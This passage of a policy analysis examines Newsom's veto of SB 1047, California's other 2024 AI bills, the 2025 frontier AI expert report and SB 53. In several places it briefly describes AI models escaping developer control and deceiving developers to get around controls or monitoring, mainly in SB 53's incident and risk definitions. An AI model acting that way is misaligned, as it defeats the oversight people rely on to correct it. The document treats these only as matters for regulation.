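2. SB 1047 ignores all of this and looks only at the model.
3. As a result, it imposes strict standards on "even the most basic functions" when a large system performs them.
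4. So it is not the best way to protect the public.

Newsom's complaint about basic functions is misleading. Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not restrict functions. It dealt with whether a model was safe to release, and a customer who used the model to write recipes would have had no duties. The standards also varied with the danger. The bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) calls for cybersecurity "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". Mowshowitz slightly overstated his case when he wrote that a developer was "in the clear" after release, since audits and incident reports would have continued. Newsom could fairly have complained that even a harmless large model would have required a fixed amount of paperwork.

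His premise about where people use AI is right for some harms. Mowshowitz quoted a news report that said small models sometimes help to manage electrical grids or medical records, while large ones may only answer customers' questions. The bill would not have applied to a grid failure caused by a small model, even though such a failure could have led to one of the critical harms on the bill's list. Newsom did something about this problem on the day of the veto by signing SB 896, which requires the state's emergency office to analyze AI threats to critical infrastructure.

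Deployment matters much less for other harms on the list. A foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights during training, or a model could escape its developer's control during testing. Both could happen before the model is deployed, when a rule about deployment would not yet apply. SB 1047's security and shutdown duties would have applied before training began.

Misuse after release raises the same difficulty as Ng's argument about motors and blenders. One of Scott Alexander's sources generously interpreted Newsom as wanting to regulate applications. Under that approach, if OpenAI trained a model and a legal company fine-tuned it for paralegal work, the legal company would bear most of the responsibility. Alexander replied with the example of al-Qaeda fine-tuning an open model from Meta. Regulating the "application" would then mean regulating al-Qaeda, and he doubted that al-Qaeda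 would comply with California law.

The deployment objection is a good argument for use-based rules but a weak one against SB 1047, because a state can regulate both uses and models. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and another for the largest general-purpose models.

### The evidence objection

Newsom's last argument was that AI rules should follow from "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and that California should not settle for SB 1047 because it did not. The letter doesn't define the phrase. The California Governor's Office used similar words the same day when it announced that a new expert group, led by Fei-Fei Li and two others, would study frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. Newsom seems to have meant research into how fast models are improving and what dangers that brings. The group delivered its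 final report in June 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025).

As examples of the approach he favored, Newsom cited state agencies' risk analyses and forthcoming guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, whose parent agency he misnamed the "National Institute of Science and Technology". He also mentioned signing over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

Wiener called any suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", saying that some of the leading minds in AI had helped write it. This is a poor answer because experts can help write a bill without having evidence for every number in it. Hooker had a point when she wrote that nobody had justified the 10^26 figure. SB 1047 used the same figure as Biden's executive order, as Inside Global Tech noted, and the order contained no justification for it either.

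But uncertainty about where to put the threshold is not a strong reason against testing the models above it. Much of what SB 1047 required, including repeatable tests, incident reports and yearly audits, would have produced the evidence Newsom wanted. Demanding evidence before passing a law that would collect it is partly circular. Newsom could have replied that the federal government was already collecting some, since Biden's order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report the results of their safety tests. But a new president could repeal that order. Donald Trump had promised to do so on his first day in office, and he did in January 2025.

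Newsom's objection about evidence is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his letter. He cited no study for his own forecast that small models "may emerge" as more dangerous. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, which requires relying partly on forecasts, but he did not say how much evidence would be enough.

### A better case for the veto

There is a stronger defense of the veto than the one Newsom gave. A governor can't amend a policy bill, so Newsom had to weigh SB 1047 as a whole. If it missed many of the dangerous models, its benefits were smaller than they looked, and even moderate harm to innovation might have outweighed them. On this view, the gap in coverage supports a veto only because it makes that harm harder to justify. The conclusion depends on how large the harm would have been, and the letter contains no estimate.

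Alexander and Mowshowitz looked for the bill's costs in stock prices. On the first trading day after the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Alexander reasoned that if the bill threatened to devastate the industry, prices should have jumped by about a third of the expected damage, because prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance the day before the veto. Mowshowitz added that prices also barely moved on 17 September, when the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%. This is decent evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it can't rule out smaller costs. A few million dollars a year in compliance would not show up in the share price of a company worth trillions, and many startups have no public share price.

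The defense also has to account for how hard it is to fix a poor measure once it is in a statute. Hooker warned that policies are often difficult to change once introduced. She thought the thresholds in Biden's order had probably shaped the debate in Europe. Other states might have copied California in the same way.

The technology would have changed in the meantime. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that researchers propose small efficiency improvements almost every week and that some of them compound. Ten successive savings of 10% would cut the compute needed for a given result by about 65%.

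Newsom wrote that a regulatory framework must keep pace with the technology, but he did not mention that SB 1047 let the state update its compute threshold. The state could not, however, update the bill's $100 million minimum. According to Heim and Koessler, the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At their 2024 price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the trend continued, the same training run would cost about $25 million after 4.2 years and fall outside the law, even if the model was just as dangerous.

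If Newsom expected a better bill in 2025, waiting a year would also sacrifice fairly little protection. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the bill's audits would not have started until 2026.

This is a respectable case, but it has two weaknesses. California's legislature often amends laws, so Newsom could have signed the bill and asked for a change to the $100 million minimum. And if the problem was the drafting, his office could have said so while there was still time to fix it. Wiener said he would have welcomed such input during the legislative process.

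### Reactions to the veto

The bill's sponsors were angry. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble", and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Alexander suspected that donors had swayed Newsom, above all the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to the campaign against the 2021 recall and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The donation and lobbying are a possible motive for the veto, but they don't show that Conway changed Newsom's mind.

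Mowshowitz thought the real reason for the veto was worry about the industry, successful lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions, or some mixture of these. He allowed that Newsom might honestly have believed the bill would do harm. He also noted that the bill was popular. In a poll whose wording Ball had helped draft, 62% supported it and 25% opposed.

Newsom complained that the bill left small models out, but most people who welcomed the veto had other reasons. Pelosi thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate AI instead of big technology companies. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, found this funny given Newsom's complaint. A writer at From the New World objected to the liability rules, which he claimed would force companies to "fight and censor their own customers".

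Ball was the only person Mowshowitz could find who took any of Newsom's explanation as genuine, and the explanation worried Ball. California already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, and Ball feared that use-based regulation would spread this kind of paperwork through the whole economy. Samuel Hammond, another policy analyst, predicted that the bill's opponents would regret turning down a narrow law on frontier models, because the next law might cover models of every size.

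### Testing the letter against later decisions

Ball and Hammond were both assuming that Newsom would act on what he had written. If the letter stated his real standard, his later decisions should show three things:

- He should favor use-based rules for AI in high-risk settings, especially where it makes important decisions about people or handles sensitive data.
- He should decline laws that apply to a model or developer because of size alone.
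- He should ask for evidence before he regulates, including when he likes the bill.

One veto of a use-based bill would not refute this. The letter describes the kind of law Newsom wanted, but a bill of that kind can still be badly drafted, too expensive or redundant. He vetoed nearly 16% of all bills in 2024, so he would probably reject one or two of every ten use-based AI bills even if he treated them like any others. It would be stronger evidence against this if he rejected most of the use-based bills on important decisions, from different authors and on different subjects, and never signed a corrected version.

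Signing a law with a compute threshold would conflict with Newsom's objection to regulating models by size if size alone triggered the law's duties. The conflict would be smaller if the duties also depended on capabilities or uses, or if new evidence had shown that compute predicted danger better than he had thought.

The best test of whether Newsom meant what he wrote is how he handled bills on high-risk uses that the industry strongly opposed. If he meant it, he should have signed at least the well-drafted ones. A ban on sexual deepfakes is weaker evidence. A governor who sincerely preferred use-based rules would sign it, but so would one who only wanted to avoid a fight with the largest AI companies, since few of them would object.

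## The AI bills Newsom signed and vetoed in 2024

In his veto letter, Newsom cited over a dozen recently signed bills on "specific, known risks" as proof that he was willing to regulate AI. An announcement from his office the same day gives the total as 17 but lists 18 bills.

Four of the 18 impose no duties on anyone outside government. SB 896 assigns work to state agencies, AB 2876 and SB 1288 have education officials look at AI in schools, and AB 2885 only sets a common definition of AI. Of the remaining 14, AB 1831 and SB 1381 make the same change to the law on child pornography, which leaves 13 distinct measures. One could also drop AB 2013, on training data, because it isn't aimed at any particular harm. The count is therefore 12 or 13, so Newsom's "over a dozen" is about right.

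Newsom's account of where the bills came from is less well supported. He wrote that expert work "rooted in science and fact", such as the state's own risk analyses, had led to them. The announcement links only one bill to such work, SB 896, which put parts of his 2023 executive order on AI into law. Still, people were already known to be making sexual deepfakes, so bills against them didn't require a forecast of AI capabilities.

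The table shows whether each bill covers the three factors Newsom said SB 1047 left out: high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data. He didn't define them, so the last column involves some judgment.

| Bill | Harm addressed | Who is bound | Deployment criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1008 | Misuse of personal information held in AI systems | Businesses under the state privacy act | Sensitive data |
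| AB 1831, SB 1381 | AI-generated child sexual abuse images | Anyone | None |
| AB 1836 | Unauthorized digital copies of dead performers | Anyone who makes or distributes them | None |
| AB 2013 | Secrecy about training data | Developers of public generative AI | None |
| AB 2355 | Undisclosed AI in political ads | Political committees | None |
| AB 2602 | Vague contracts for digital copies of performers | Parties to the contracts | None |
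| AB 2655 | Deceptive election content online | Platforms with at least 1 million California users | None |
| AB 2839 | Deceptive election ads and material | Committees and others who distribute it | None |
| AB 2876, SB 1288 | Schools unprepared for AI | State education officials | None |
| AB 2885 | Inconsistent legal definitions | Nobody | None |
| AB 3030 | Patients unaware that AI wrote a medical message | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | High-risk environment, sensitive data |
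| SB 896 | AI threats to infrastructure, undisclosed AI in state messages | State agencies | High-risk environment |
| SB 926 | Sexual deepfakes | Anyone | None |
| SB 942 | AI images, video and audio that pass for real | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | None |
| SB 981 | Sexual deepfakes on social media | Social media platforms | None |
| SB 1120 | Software that denies medical care | Health plans and insurers | All three |

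Only four of the 18 signed bills meet any of the criteria in Newsom's veto letter. Three more do if an election counts as a high-risk environment. *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, a review by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, is right that the signed bills mostly regulate use and conduct, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated the models themselves. But most of the signed bills each target a specific present harm, and the letter's reference to critical decisions suggests something broader.

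### AI in health care

SB 1120 is the closest match to what Newsom asked for. Before a health insurer pays for a treatment, it often checks whether the patient needs it, a process called utilization review. Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, wrote the bill to keep software from making that decision. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports Becker's point that insurers nationwide denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that patients appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. Those figures cover denials of every kind, so they don't measure how often software was responsible. The evidence on software was thinner. In a November 2023 lawsuit, plaintiffs accused UnitedHealthcare of using AI to deny claims.

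The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the field, may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. Insurers may still use software in the review, but it must draw on the patient's own records and not just on group data. State regulators can inspect the software, and a health plan that willfully breaks these rules commits a crime.

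The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", whatever its size, so it applies to a simple scoring formula as well as a frontier model. An insurer can't avoid the rules by hiring someone else to do the reviews, because the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) applies them to contractors too. A hurried doctor could still accept whatever the software recommends, and that would be hard for a regulator to detect.

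AB 3030, a much lighter bill, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, and how to reach a person. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires the notice at the top of a letter or email, on screen throughout a chat or video, and at the start and end of a recorded message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed.

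Like SB 1120, AB 3030 applies to AI systems of any size, and it covers even doctors who practice alone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities* describes the law's scope as "narrow" and "use-based", and notes that it may indirectly push developers to build the necessary features into their products. AB 3030 sets no standard for accuracy, so a clinic that sends out bad advice from a chatbot has complied with it if the advice is properly labeled, though the clinic may have broken other laws.

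SB 1120 and AB 3030 are good evidence that Newsom would sign rules on how AI is used in a high-risk setting. They are weaker evidence that he would do so against the AI industry's wishes, because they impose duties on insurers and health care providers rather than on the companies that train models.

### Two transparency laws

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers who offer a generative AI system to the public in California to post a summary of its training data. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), the summary must cover where the data came from, roughly how much there was, whether it included copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those built for national defense and available only to federal bodies.

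It sets no minimum size. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning. The law firm Goodwin (2025) thought this could bring in a vast array of businesses that build products on the leading models.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 about model size doesn't apply to AB 2013, but his objection about deployment fits it almost perfectly. AB 2013 requires the same paperwork for a chatbot that suggests recipes as for one that gives medical advice. Newsom signed it anyway, so ignoring deployment was apparently not enough to make him veto a bill. He could fairly treat the two bills differently because posting a summary costs far less than safety testing and a yearly audit, which suggests that his main objection to SB 1047 was how heavy its duties were.

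SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, originally applied only to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. It required their providers to embed a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems created, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their system. AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024) gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

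The limit depends on users rather than computation, so it would cover a small model with two million users but not an enormous one with half a million. That makes some sense if the concern is a flood of unmarked images. But someone who wanted to deceive people could use a less popular generator, and viewers who had learned to check for marks might then trust the unmarked result more. Newsom warned about this "false sense of security" in his SB 1047 letter, and it's arguably a bigger problem here, since a labeling law is largely meant to reassure people.

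California has since removed the limit with SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026, which extends the act to any generative AI system open to the public in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The act was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so the limit applied for only about two months. Newsom had signed the original act, which left out small systems, and he signed the fix two years later. He could likewise have signed SB 1047 and fixed its gap later.

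AB 2655, the election law for platforms, also applies only to those with at least a million users. AB 1008 indirectly excludes many small businesses, because the privacy act it amends exempts them.

### The deepfake laws and the courts

The laws on sexual images apply regardless of which model produced the image, and one applies whether or not AI was involved. SB 926 makes it a crime to create and distribute a realistic fake sexual image of an identifiable person if the distributor knows or should know that it will cause serious distress, and it does. SB 981 requires social media platforms to give people a way to report such images and have them removed. AB 1831 and SB 1381 extend the law on child pornography to images generated or altered with AI. These laws deal with images that already exist and don't require developers of image generators to prevent people from making them.

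On 2 October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom signed AB 2839, a federal judge blocked most of the election law as a likely violation of the First Amendment. The law doubled the period in which committees and others may not knowingly distribute deceptive AI-generated election material, from 60 days to 120, among other changes. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris using an AI imitation of her voice, had sued to stop it. The judge, John Mendez, wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", according to MultiState.

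In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839 and AB 2655. He ruled that AB 2839 restricted too much protected speech, and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The rulings left in place AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose AI in their ads.

Newsom had said at Dreamforce that some of the year's other AI bills were "more surgical" than SB 1047, but the judge saw at least one of them very differently. A law aimed at a particular use of AI can still be imprecise, and if that use is political speech, the law must also comply with the First Amendment. This weakens the idea that use-based rules are the safe choice, though it is little evidence of whether SB 1047 was a good bill.

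### The other vetoes

Newsom vetoed four more AI bills that September. Two would have limited how government uses AI, and two concerned autonomous vehicles.

SB 892, by Senator Steve Padilla, would have required the state's Department of Technology to write standards for buying automated decision systems, which are software that makes, or substantially helps make, decisions about people. From 2027, every state contract for such a system would have had to meet those standards. A coalition of business groups asked for a veto in *SB 892 (Padilla) Public Contracts* (2024), a letter published by the technology trade association CCIA. The coalition argued that the bill would ban all such purchases until the state finished its regulations. The Governor of California's *SB 892 Veto Message* (2024) expresses support for the bill's aim and points to AB 302, a 2023 law under which the department was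 already compiling an inventory of the high-risk systems that state agencies use.

SB 1220 would have barred state and local agencies from using call centers for public benefits if AI there eliminated or automated the core of a worker's job. It would have allowed software that only helped the workers. The bill would also have extended to local governments an existing rule that such workers be in California. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1220 Veto Message*, wrote that a prohibition "would be premature" while his administration was still working on the inventory and on criteria for judging how AI affects state workers. Wanting the facts first is consistent with his objection to SB 1047 about evidence.

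AB 2286 would have required a human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle weighing 10,000 pounds or more. Newsom's veto seems at first to contradict his SB 1047 letter, because a heavy truck on a public road is a high-risk environment in the ordinary sense. Newsom (2024) gave several reasons for the veto in *AB 2286 Veto Message*. Thirty-five other jurisdictions had authorized testing of such vehicles, and California was the only state that actively prohibited them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had also just drafted rules that would keep the trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour, exclude passengers and hazardous cargo, and require companies to earn permission for driverless operation in stages.

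The contradiction is therefore smaller than it looks. Driverless heavy trucks remained illegal in California after that veto, whereas the veto of SB 1047 left nothing in its place. And the DMV's draft was a use-based rule. Still, critics had reason to doubt Newsom's timetable. When he vetoed a nearly identical bill in September 2023, he said to expect draft rules in the coming months, but the DMV didn't publish them until the following summer, according to Land Line, a magazine for truckers.

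Newsom also wrote that his office had offered several rounds of amendments to AB 2286, without success. By contrast, MultiState noted that there were no reports of him joining the negotiations over SB 1047 or telling those working on it what he thought.

The last of the four, AB 3061, would have made autonomous vehicle companies report more data about incidents. This was the kind of evidence Newsom said he wanted, but the bill may have been redundant because the DMV's draft rules also called for fuller reporting. The same day he vetoed it, he signed AB 1777, which lets police issue notices to the companies when their vehicles break traffic laws.

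In his veto messages on SB 892, SB 1220 and AB 2286, Newsom pointed each time to work that his own administration was already doing. He may have thought that agencies could adapt faster than statutes, or he may have preferred to keep control of the subject. The messages are consistent with both explanations.

### Was he harder on AI bills than on others?

Newsom vetoed five AI bills, including SB 1047, and signed the 18 on his list, a veto rate of 22%. By CalMatters' count, he vetoed nearly 16% of all bills that year. At that rate, he would have vetoed between three and four of the 23 AI bills, about one fewer than he did. If each AI bill had an independent 16% chance of a veto, there would be about a 30% chance of five or more vetoes.

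The total also depends on what counts as an AI bill. His list leaves out AB 1777 and another bill he signed, AB 2905, which requires automated phone calls to disclose when they use an AI-generated voice. Adding them lowers the veto rate to 20%.

Nine of these 25 bills deal with high-risk environments, critical decisions or sensitive data: the four in the table, AB 1777, and the four vetoed bills just described. Newsom vetoed four of those nine and only one of the other 16, SB 1047. Anyone who took his SB 1047 letter at its word would have expected roughly the opposite. The numbers are tiny, and another reader might sort the bills differently, so the pattern is only suggestive.

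The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog had a simpler explanation, that Newsom had listened to Meta, Google and OpenAI. That may be true of SB 1047, but it explains less about the other four vetoes, because none of those bills was mainly about the companies that train large models.

### AB 2930, the bill that never reached him

Of that year's AI bills, AB 2930 came closest to the kind of law the veto letter described. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, wrote it to prevent discrimination by automated decision systems. In its broad form, it covered important decisions, including those about jobs, housing, credit, education and health care. Companies that built or used the software would have had to assess it for discrimination before using it and every year afterward. They would also have had to tell people when software was helping make decisions about them and, if a decision was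 fully automated, offer another process where feasible.

The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed the bill. In August 2024 senators narrowed it to decisions about employment, but the full Senate did not vote on it before the session ended. The Security Industry Association's *Update on California AI Measures* (2024) records the outcome as "Did not clear Senate".

Newsom therefore never had to choose between a broad use-based rule and the businesses that opposed it. Governors sometimes stop a bill by privately warning legislators that they will veto it, but saying Newsom did so here would be speculation. The bill's failure is evidence about the Senate and can't be counted for or against him.

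Newsom's 2024 record is limited evidence because he received no bill that year setting general rules for software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, although Colorado had just passed one. MultiState suggested that California lawmakers might be leaving the matter to the state's privacy agency, which was in the early stages of writing rules on automated decisions.

Newsom's veto letter came four weeks after AB 2930 died. It faulted SB 1047 for ignoring critical decisions but didn't ask the legislature to revive AB 2930, which dealt with them. His announcement that day promised only talks with academics, labor and business about using generative AI in the workplace. Bauer-Kahan introduced a successor bill, AB 1018, in 2025.

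## The expert report and the signing of SB 53, 2025

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that three experts would study how California should govern frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had argued against the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, supports some of Newsom's objections and weakens others. He cited it when he signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

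### The working group and its evidence

The lead writers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie, worked with 18 other scholars, all from the three leaders' institutions. The outside reviewers came from several sides of the 2024 argument. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers Andrew Ng had credited with the idea that safety is not a property of models. The group published a draft in March and received over 60 responses. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

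*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It relied mostly on existing work: an international scientific review led by Bengio, AI companies' own test results, and the histories of the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels.

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 did not rest on empirical analysis. His experts took a broad view of evidence, counting forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. Because the science of testing AI was so immature, they also favored rules that would produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting, both of which SB 1047 would have required. The report therefore gives little support to a strict version of Newsom's objection,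 that a state should have the facts before it passes a law.

The evidence of danger had also grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test in their field. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In the last two cases, the companies were describing their own products, and they had some reason to advertise their models' capabilities but little reason to exaggerate the danger of selling them.

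All three examples are leading models from large developers, the kind SB 1047 was meant to cover. But Bommasani and colleagues also noted that the computation needed for a given level of performance had fallen, citing R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This decline supports Newsom's objection to regulating models by size.

### Disclosure, outside assessment and incident reports

The report's motto is "trust but verify". To build trust, it called for developers to publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects on society. It cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on disclosure. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for steps to reduce them, and 15% for what happened after release.

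Bommasani and colleagues concluded that disclosure is not enough without independent verification. They drew largely on the example of the tobacco industry, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly stressed doubt. Outside assessors are more numerous and more varied than a company's own testers, and they can be free of commercial ties to it. Because some companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. They did not specify a yearly audit like the one in SB 1047, and several people who commented on the draft warned that the field had few standards and little experience.

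The group recommended that the state require developers to report incidents and let users report them voluntarily. It advised starting with a small set of tightly defined harms, since a broad definition could bury important reports under trivial ones. It also suggested giving agencies the power to widen the definition as the state learned more.

The report also favors protecting whistleblowers. An employee may see their company break its own safety policy when releasing a model, which could be dangerous but legal. Many existing laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, so Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider covering a wider range of warnings. They thought that including contractors would improve accountability but cost companies more.

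### Four kinds of threshold

A law on frontier models needs some way to decide which developers it covers. The working group compared four.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer knows the answer | The working group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Generally undesirable in its usual forms |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training | Should not stand alone |
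| The model's abilities | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Promising, but few tests are trustworthy enough |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Promising, but hard to measure for open models |

The objection to thresholds based on a developer's size is that a small company can build an influential and risky model. The group gave DeepSeek as an example, and even OpenAI and Anthropic were small by some conventional measures. Such a threshold might also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

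The group's case for compute was much the same as the one Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made in 2024, that a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders may be able to check the figure. The group also shared Sara Hooker's concern that more efficient methods soon make any fixed number out of date. It added that image, text and audio models need very different amounts of compute, and that compute predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how a developer releases a model or how people use it. These problems had recently grown worse because developers were shifting computation from training to answering questions, and were training models on the output of other models, which makes the total harder to count.

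Bommasani and colleagues concluded that if lawmakers use training compute at all, it may work best as an initial filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler had recommended the same thing. Some people who commented on the draft defended compute thresholds as necessary, while others wanted a firmer rejection. The final version criticized reliance on compute alone more strongly than the draft had.

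The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also recommended that the state be able to replace a measure altogether, not just change its threshold. It cited the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk but lets regulators consider other factors, such as whether it has 10,000 business users. A scientific panel can also alert regulators to a model below that threshold.

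This advice partly supports Newsom. His experts agreed that compute is a poor measure of danger, and they took seriously the possibility that small developers could build dangerous models. But they did not conclude that a law should avoid compute, which SB 1047 had used roughly as a filter. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the lawyers Arnold and Bernardo (2025) praised the draft for recognizing that different policies need different criteria for deciding whom they cover. They noted that a law against discrimination by software concerns different systems and companies from a law on frontier models.

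### How SB 53 took shape

Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to incorporate the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53's sponsors were the Secure AI Project and two groups that had also sponsored SB 1047, Economic Security California Action and Encode.

That summer's version required a yearly outside audit of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final bill has no such requirement. The Assembly made its last amendments on 5 September, and the Senate accepted them by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

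### What SB 53 requires

The law's full name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that has started training such a model is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

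The law is about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
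- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition apparently does not cover a cyberattack that a criminal plans with a model's help and directs at every step, because the model is not acting without human oversight. SB 1047 would have covered an attack on critical infrastructure if a model had given precise instructions for it.

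Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any significant change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

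Under SB 53, each company in effect writes its own safety standard, and the state can penalize it for breaking that standard. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or forbid the release of a dangerous model. This approach avoids making legislators choose technical rules that would soon be out of date, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague standards, because specific promises are easier to break.

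Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send summaries of any risks from internal use of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

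Developers have 15 days to tell the office about a "critical safety incident". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
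- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees keep their rights under general labor law, which mainly protects them when they report violations of the law. Jason Winshell of the San Francisco Public Press criticized the narrow coverage and reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had reduced the number of people eligible.

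The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

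| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Developers | All developers of covered models | All frontier developers, with the main duties for those above $500 million in revenue |
| Harm | "Mass casualties", $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
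| Main duties | Follow a safety protocol, secure the model, take reasonable care, and hold back models with an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish transparency reports |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people |
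| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue for damages | No damages clause for catastrophic harm |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Computing providers | Must identify large customers | No duties |
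| Changes to the compute threshold | By agency regulation | By the legislature, after yearly recommendations |

Goodwin (2025) described SB 1047 as a "stricter version" of SB 53, which is accurate for almost every row. The main exceptions are that SB 53 has no minimum training cost and requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

### What became of the size objection

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models. But SB 53, which he signed in 2025, has the same compute threshold, so a small, specialized biology model falls outside both bills.

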